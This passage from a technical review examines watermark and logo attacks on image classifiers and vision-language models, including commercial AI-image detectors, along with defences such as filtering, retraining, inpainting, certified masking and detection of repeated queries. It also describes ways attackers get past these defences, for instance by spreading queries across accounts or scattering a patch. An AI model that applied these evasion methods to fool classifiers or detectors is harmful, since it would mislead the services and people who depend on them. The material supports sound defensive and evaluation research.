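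The choice of target labels also helped the attacks succeed, because the logos in the published examples depict their targets: Evernote's elephant for "elephant" and Ferrari's horse for "horse". A model that answers "elephant" has, in a sense, recognised the logo correctly and ignored the rest of the scene. The results show that such a logo can outweigh the main subject, but not that an attacker could use a logo to produce a label unrelated to what the logo depicts.

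An experiment that switched off parts of the method, on a separate selection of pictures, supports this reading. The full method succeeded on 71.17% of pairs, and removing the nine pattern numbers lowered that to 50.39%. According to the published formulas, the version without them fills the outline with one flat colour, so the silhouette, its colour and its placement account for most of the success. Fixing the position and size lowered the rate to 49.09%, so placement matters a great deal even when the attacker can repaint the logo. Fixing the two colours lowered it only to 63.12%.

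The search tries up to 20 designs in each of 200 rounds and runs both models on every design, so it needs at most 8,000 evaluations per pair. It stops early when a design clearly works, but a failed attack uses all 8,000. Failed attacks alone bring the average to at least about 4,400 evaluations on RGBDT500 and 5,700 on COCO.

The team also gave the finished pictures to six models that write captions and answer questions, without changing the logos. On average, 30% of captions for ordinary pictures and 41% for infrared ones mentioned the target as present in the scene. Four of the six models use the same type of CLIP network that the attack targeted, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. The logos affected answers to general questions less. For example, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 72.7% to 70.8%.

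LoSA's success rates come from CLIP models choosing among 30 or 31 labels. A longer list would add more labels that compete with the target, including similar animals. Both LoSA and Web Artifact Attacks pasted the marks onto digital pictures. A printed logo would also have to work from different angles and in different light. The infrared half is even more doubtful, because a thermal camera records heat, and two colours printed on the same cloth may look identical in its images.

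### Ordinary watermarks on documents

A watermark can disrupt a model without any search. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, asked four open models multiple-choice questions about 100 pages of text, charts and tables. They added black watermarks at half opacity and measured the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% drop.

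The largest loss was 36%. Five marks scattered over the page usually did more damage than one mark in the centre or a corner, even when the total area was the same. Qwen2.5-VL lost at most 8% in any test.

The study also includes a blank-patch control. On average, the word "MARK" reduced the models' accuracy by 14%, the symbols "###" by 13%, and a plain rectangle in the same place by 9%. The rectangle hides more of the page than the characters do, so occlusion can't fully explain the drop. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the meaning of the marks. That is hard to reconcile with the result for "###", which has no meaning related to the page but reduced accuracy almost as much as the word. Character-like shapes may interfere with reading regardless of their meaning. With only 100 pages, the one-point difference between the word and the symbols could easily be due to chance.

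### Commercial models of 2026

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, tested logos on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model whether a picture was real (a photograph) or fake (AI-generated). A Google Gemini logo was meant to make real pictures seem fake, and a Getty Images logo to make fake pictures seem real. Each logo was almost opaque, as high as a line of text, and placed at the top centre of the picture. As a control, they put two random words there instead.

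The table gives the share of correct answers that each mark reversed.

| Model and pictures | Real to fake, Gemini logo | Real to fake, random words | Fake to real, Getty logo | Fake to real, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Ivy-Fake | 41.4% | 6.7% | 46.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4, GenImage | 34.2% | 2.0% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Ivy-Fake | 30.8% | 8.9% | 31.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GenImage | 36.9% | 0.7% | 38.0% | 6.1% |

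The random words rule out occlusion as the main cause, but they don't show whether the models made the kind of mistake a classifier makes when a logo causes it to label a cat as a carton. A Getty Images logo is some evidence that a picture is a photograph, and a person who couldn't tell from the picture might use it too. The models were also poor at spotting fakes even without a logo. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised only 329 of the 1,000 fakes from GenImage, and adding the logo reversed about 125 of those answers.

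When Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, one of the two larger versions had the highest attack success rate in seven of ten settings. This seems to conflict with the sticky-note tests, in which larger language models resisted misleading words better. Letting models reason before answering also made attacks more successful in 42 of 48 comparisons. The difference between the two kinds of test may come from how much other evidence the image contains. A clock next to the word "taxi" is still plainly a clock, so a larger model can more easily discount the word. In a picture with no obvious sign of being fake, the logo may be the clearest evidence available, and reasoning gives the model more opportunity to use it.

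Logos affected some models much more than others. On Ivy-Fake, they led GLM-4.6V-Flash, another open model, to change only about 4% to 6% of its correct answers. Ivy-xDetector, a model trained to detect fakes, changed almost none of its correct answers when the Gemini logo appeared on real pictures from Ivy-Fake, but 70% when the Getty logo appeared on fake ones.

Lee and colleagues chose the logos by hand and kept them in one place, so their rates don't show how much optimising the position would help. In a side test on two specialised detectors, the average success rate varied only between 34% and 38% when the marks were moved among six positions along the top and bottom. Raising the opacity from 5% to 95% increased it from 12.5% to 34%. These averages cover written labels, instructions and file paths as well as logos. They suggest that for this task a mark mainly has to be legible, while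 the 2020 attack depends heavily on position. Asking the same commercial models to name the object in a photograph, with the logo at both random and searched positions, would show whether position also matters little in ordinary recognition.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness in six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers laid text with sharp outlines over other text made of soft shading. People read both layers correctly in 96% of the pictures. Most of the models read the sharp text nearly as well as people did, but none read the shaded text in more than 1% of the pictures, even when the instructions described both layers. When the researchers shrank the pictures until the sharp lines disappeared, the models read the shaded text almost perfectly. The test measured only transcription,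 but it suggests that a crisp watermark over soft or faded print could stop a model from reading words that people can still read.

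## Which defences work against visible watermarks?

Researchers designed most early defences to remove noise, and a visible watermark passes through them almost intact. Defences that hide or erase one region of the picture suit watermarks better, but they work best when the mark is small or the defender knows what it looks like.

### Filters made for noise

Jia and Cao tested three filters that process a picture before classification. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, ComDefend is a neural network that compresses the picture, and HGD is a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise. The table shows the results on ResNet101. For logos, each range runs from the result at the smallest size to the result at the largest.

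| Filter | Single-pixel attack | Boundary attack | CMU logo | 2020 conference logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 24% | 13% | 92–100% | 83–97% |
| ComDefend | 17% | 13% | 82–99% | 82–97% |
| HGD | 42% | 34% | 94–98% | 90–97% |

Jia and Cao don't define these percentages, but they are probably the share of already successful examples that the network still mislabelled after filtering. They are very unlikely to be ordinary success rates, because in the tuning test the smallest conference logo fooled the unfiltered ResNet101 on only 60% of the pictures, and the single-pixel attack succeeded on 5%. If they are shares of successful examples, JPEG would reduce the smallest conference logo's success rate from 60% to about 50% of all pictures (0.60 × 0.83).

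The logo survives JPEG compression because JPEG removes mainly fine detail. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block by its average brightness and a set of increasingly fine patterns, and rounds the finest patterns most heavily. Changing one pixel by 200 levels shifts its block's average by only about 3 levels, and rounding can remove much of the rest of the change. A black logo at α = 100 on a bright area darkens every block beneath it by 78 levels, a change that JPEG preserves. A good compressor has to keep logos because photographs also contain real ones, on shirts and shop signs.

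The comparison with the boundary attack is less informative. That attack ends with an image that is only just misclassified, so almost any disturbance can restore the correct label. The watermark search keeps lowering the correct class's score and can leave a wider margin. A fairer test would compare images in which the wrong label leads the correct one by a similar margin.

Jia and Cao also don't report how the filters affect clean pictures. If a filter blurs a picture enough to cause an error by itself, the example still counts as a survivor. But filtering finished examples may make the defence look stronger than it is. When a real service filters every upload, a black-box attacker's queries pass through the filter too, so the attacker is already searching for a watermark that still works after filtering.

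### Retraining on watermarked pictures

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Jia and Cao retrained ResNet101 three times, each time with examples made from a different mark, and then attacked each network with all three marks. The table gives the success rates for marks of the same size as in training.

| Mark used in training | MIT logo | 2020 conference logo | Red text |
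|---|---|---|---|
| MIT logo | 50% | 74% | 91% |
| 2020 conference logo | 78% | 43% | 85% |
| Red text | 71% | 72% | 44% |

Training with a watermark helped against that same mark, though the attack still worked on 43% to 50% of the pictures. It also helped against a larger version of the mark. Enlarging the mark raised the attack's success rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 8 to 10 points for the same increase in logo size on the ordinary ResNet101. The training didn't help against other designs, which suggests that the network learned to discount one particular mark rather than to recognise partly covered objects.

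Jia and Cao conclude that training on one watermark makes a network more vulnerable to others. To support this, they would need each mark's success rate on the original network, measured with the same pictures and search settings. The tuning test gives one such figure, 60% for the conference logo. Training on the MIT logo raised it to 74%, and training on red text raised it to 72%. For red text, the closest baseline is the average for all five text colours on ResNet101, which ranged from 66% to 76% depending on font size. The red text rates of 85% and 91% are well above that range, so the claim is plausible.

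But the retrained networks may simply be worse classifiers. Suppose the original network labelled every test picture correctly and the conference logo fooled it on 60% of them. Suppose a retrained network then mislabelled 35% of the clean pictures, and the logo fooled it on 60% of the rest. If the attack's success rate included those initial errors, it would rise to 74%, even though the network was no more vulnerable to the logo. Measuring each retrained network's accuracy on clean pictures would settle this. Retraining a fourth network for equally long without watermarks would show whether retraining alone had caused any of the change.

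A stronger version of the defence would train on many logos and texts at random positions. The defender owns the network, so testing a mark takes only computing time. The results above give little reason to expect that training on a few known marks will protect against an unfamiliar one.

### Finding the mark and filling it in

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) classifies Adv-watermark as a patch attack. That suggests a different defence, which is to find and repair the altered region. Hayes took this approach from research on removing watermarks in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (2018).

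If the defender knows where the patch is, Hayes's method fills the area from its edge inwards. It estimates each missing pixel from nearby known pixels and the direction in which their brightness changes. The result only has to stop the patch from working, so Hayes chose a fast method over an accurate one.

A defender usually has to find the patch before removing it. Hayes calculates a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the network's predicted label. An adversarial patch tends to produce a dense cluster of influential pixels, while those in an ordinary photograph are more spread out. The method keeps the strongest pixels, joins nearby ones into groups, discards the small groups and blacks out the larger ones.

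The table shows how often the two versions defeated LaVAN, an attack that fills a small region with optimised noise, on the classifier VGG19.

| Area of the patch | Known location, untargeted | Unknown location, untargeted | Unknown location, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 94% | 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 88% | 30% | 67% |
| 25% | 69% | 14% | 15% |

The middle column is the closest match to the 2020 watermark attack, which is also untargeted. Hayes points out that an untargeted attack stops at the first wrong label, so the patch has a weaker influence and is harder to find than in a targeted attack. The method that looks for the patch also caused errors on 12% of clean images, which lowered VGG19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%.

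Watermarks could be harder still to find this way. If a logo works by hiding a dog's face, the pixels that support the new label may be elsewhere in the picture. The defence could then black out the wrong region and leave the logo visible.

Watermarks have one weakness that opaque patches lack, because the host image still shows through. A defender who knows the mark's design, position and opacity can reverse the blending formula:

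host = (255 × new pixel − α × watermark) / (255 − α)

Rounding the new pixel to a whole number may have changed it by up to half a level. At α = 200, this leads to an error of at most 2.3 levels in the recovered host pixel. Even a fairly strong watermark is therefore almost completely reversible, unless someone has since compressed or resized the picture. Dekel and colleagues describe adding the same watermark consistently to many images as a security flaw. An attacker who reuses one logo creates a similar weakness for the defender to exploit, although the logo's position and opacity change from picture to picture.

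Zhang and colleagues tested three defences, inspired by Hayes's work, against LoSA, their attack that recolours the inside of a logo. The first defence used the position of the logo's centre, the second used no information about the logo's geometry, and the third used its shape and size. The table gives the share of pictures to which the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen label.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Infrared pictures | Both pictures of a pair |
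|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.05% | 64.47% | 64.47% |
| Centre known | 63.42% | 59.47% | 56.84% |
| Nothing known | 56.58% | 43.16% | 38.95% |
| Shape and size known | 51.84% | 26.84% | 21.84% |

The last column makes the defences look more effective than they are for a system with an ordinary camera. An attack on a pair fails if it fails on either picture, and most of the improvement came from the infrared pictures. On ordinary pictures, the attack still worked more than half the time against the best defence. The defence given the logo's centre did worse than the one given no information, so the three defences must differ in more than the information they use. Zhang and colleagues also reused finished attack pictures, and a new search against the defended model might have succeeded more often.

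Hayes tested an attack designed to get around his defence. It still changed 2% of the pixels but scattered them over a quarter of the picture, and the defence stopped 30% of attacks, down from 98%. When the attack could use the whole picture, the defence stopped under 5%. A solid logo can't be scattered like this. A line of thin letters or a repeated watermark is more spread out, so it may evade a defence that looks for one dense cluster.

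Filling the gap with a neural network creates another weakness. *Markpainting* (Khachaturov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) alters a picture so that a network filling part of it paints in something the picture's owner chose, such as the watermark an editor was trying to remove. This also worked on networks with other designs and training data. An attacker could use the same method to make a repair network restore the adversarial logo, but would have to change the host image as well, so the attack would no longer consist only of an ordinary mark.

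### Masks with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration within stated limits can change the answer for certain pictures. *PatchCleanser* (2021) presents one that works with any image classifier. It uses a set of masks arranged so that any patch up to a given size lies completely under at least one of them, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and record the label.
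2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second cover. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

The guarantee covers pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such a picture. One mask, m, hides the patch completely, so the masked picture is the same as it would have been without the attack. The classifier labels it correctly with m alone and with any second mask. Another mask may leave the patch visible and lead to a wrong label. But adding m as the second mask hides the patch and restores the right label, so the wrong label fails the test in step 3. The defence therefore returns the right label, whether a majority or a minority of the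 first masks produced it.

This proof holds whatever the patch looks like, whether noise, a university logo or red text, and at any opacity. It also holds against an attacker who knows the defence.

Princeton CITP's *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and guaranteed a correct label for 62.1% even with a square patch covering 2% of the picture. This 62.1% certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under such attacks, because the defence can also label pictures correctly without a guarantee.

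Certified accuracy can be much lower when a small detail determines the label. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of traffic signs against patches covering 2.4% of the picture. A single mask could hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. They then trained the network on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean pictures with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

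Real patches gave a similar result. With normal training, the defence lowered accuracy on attacked signs from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network misread the masked pictures. With the new training, the defence raised it from 80.7% to 85.7%. Saxena and colleagues designed these patches to fool the undefended network, so an attacker who took the masks into account might cause more errors, though not on the certified pictures.

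The defence is also slow. A grid of 36 masks gives 666 combinations, counting each single mask, and certifying a picture requires a correct answer on all of them. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masks. It arranges them so that every possible patch lies completely under several of them, then recognises the right label by how often it appears. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's. Its ImageNet tests used square patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the picture. The defender has to know the patch's size.

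Many watermarks are larger than that. The smallest square logo in Jia and Cao's main tests covers 6.25% of the picture, about twice the largest patch in the CertMask tests. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, notes that larger patches need larger masks. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, each mask has to be p + s − 1 pixels wide. On a 224-pixel picture with a 6 × 6 grid, that gives:

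| Square logo | Width of each mask | Picture hidden by one mask | Picture hidden by two masks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels (scale 1/4) | 84 pixels | 14% | 28% |
| 149 pixels (scale 2/3) | 161 pixels | 52% | 84% |

To certify a picture against the largest logo, the classifier would have to recognise the object from as little as 16% of the picture, wherever that part was, and few photographs are likely to pass. A finer grid would allow slightly smaller masks, but they could not be smaller than the logo, and using more of them would require more checks.

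Masks have to fit a watermark's shape as well as its area. A conference logo 56 pixels wide and 19 high covers only 2% of the picture, but masks designed for a square patch of 3% are guaranteed to cover only marks up to about 39 pixels wide, so the logo can stick out from under every mask. Rectangular masks would solve this for a known shape, though a line of text across the whole picture would need masks just as long. The proof also assumes a single patch, so it doesn't apply to a mark repeated across the picture.

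Certified defences against patches could also work against small watermarks. In the face tests, the MIT logo still succeeded on 54% of photographs when it was 28 pixels wide, or 1.6% of the picture. A defence certified for patches of 2% would apply to a logo of this size, provided that the network can recognise a face with parts of it covered.

### Changing what the model relies on

If a watermark fools a network because the network learned it as a shortcut, a defender can try to remove the shortcut without altering the picture. Developers often adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a new task by keeping it fixed, using its second-to-last layer as features, and training only a new final layer on their own pictures. Bykov and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from one such network, DenseNet-161. They ranked its features by how well each distinguished pictures with Chinese watermarks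 from clean ones, then left out the most sensitive features and trained a new final layer on Caltech-256, a collection of pictures in 256 classes.

Leaving out just 0.5% of the features made the new classes much less sensitive to the watermarks. Leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy, so the defence has very little downside for anyone who is already training a new final layer.

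The experiment measured sensitivity to randomly placed Chinese text and didn't test an attack that searches for the best position. Removing these features also can't help when a logo hides the object. The trade-off may be worse for Latin text, because a network needs some of the same features to recognise book jackets and web sites.

Users of vision-language models can describe the mark in the prompt. Qraitem and colleagues give an example from earlier work, in which "cat" is written on a photograph of a dog. The label "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". If every candidate label gets the same ending, they all match the written word about equally well, so the object has more influence on which label the model chooses.

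Qraitem and colleagues extended this to logos. One program reads any text in the picture, another detects logos and symbols, and the defence adds their descriptions to the prompt. LLaVA can write its own descriptions, so they asked it to describe any such marks itself. The defence reduced attack success by up to 15% compared with standard prompts. The reduction was smallest for graphics without text, which are the hardest to describe. Text remained the most effective kind of mark even with the defence.

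A model can learn from a description that a mark is present, but not whether the mark is relevant. A red-and-white symbol might be an attacker's addition or real evidence that the photograph is from Japan.

### Watching for repeated pictures

A service can also look for signs that an attacker is searching for a working watermark. It would store a compact fingerprint of each recent upload, compare the fingerprints of new uploads with the stored ones, and raise an alarm when one account sends many nearly identical pictures. This requires no knowledge of the logo or of why it works.

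A watermark search looks exposed to such a detector because it submits the same host image many times. The watermark attacks on video that succeeded took hundreds of queries on average, and LoSA can test up to 4,000 versions of one picture on each model. With a 56-pixel logo on a 224-pixel picture, two queries share at least 87.5% of their pixels, because they can differ only in the two places where the logo sits. Larger logos hide the repetition better, since two queries with the largest square logo may share as little as 22% of their pixels.

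Suppose the service blocks an account after 20 near-identical pictures. An attacker who tries random combinations of position and opacity would succeed 64% of the time if 5% of the combinations fool the classifier on that picture. The chance falls to 18% if 1% of them do, and to 2% if 0.1% do. The limit would therefore protect a picture much better when few combinations work. These figures are calculated for random search and assume that the service detects every repeat, but a real detector would miss some.

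Attackers can evade the detector in several ways. They can spread their queries over many accounts, or crop and recolour the host image slightly each time, though this makes the scores less reliable. They can also search on their own model, as with the marks in Web Artifact Attacks, and submit only the finished picture. This is less likely to work when the watermark's position is tuned to one classifier, so the detector should be most useful against the original form of the attack.

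False alarms are a problem too, because ordinary users also submit nearly identical images. These may be bursts of photographs, successive frames of a video, or several versions of a picture that a photographer uploads to see where the watermark looks best.

### The cost to honest pictures

Legitimate watermarks are too common for a service to use the simplest defence, which is to reject every picture with a visible mark. If 10% of uploads carry a legitimate watermark and one upload in 10,000 is a watermark attack, this defence would block about 1,000 legitimate pictures for every attack it stopped.

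A more selective check would cover the mark, run the classifier again, and send the picture to a person only if the label changed. This would still raise some false alarms, because covering part of a picture with a legitimate mark can change its label. If that happened to 12% of legitimately marked pictures, the same as the share of clean images that Hayes's method misclassified, a moderator would see about 120 false alarms per attack instead of 1,000.
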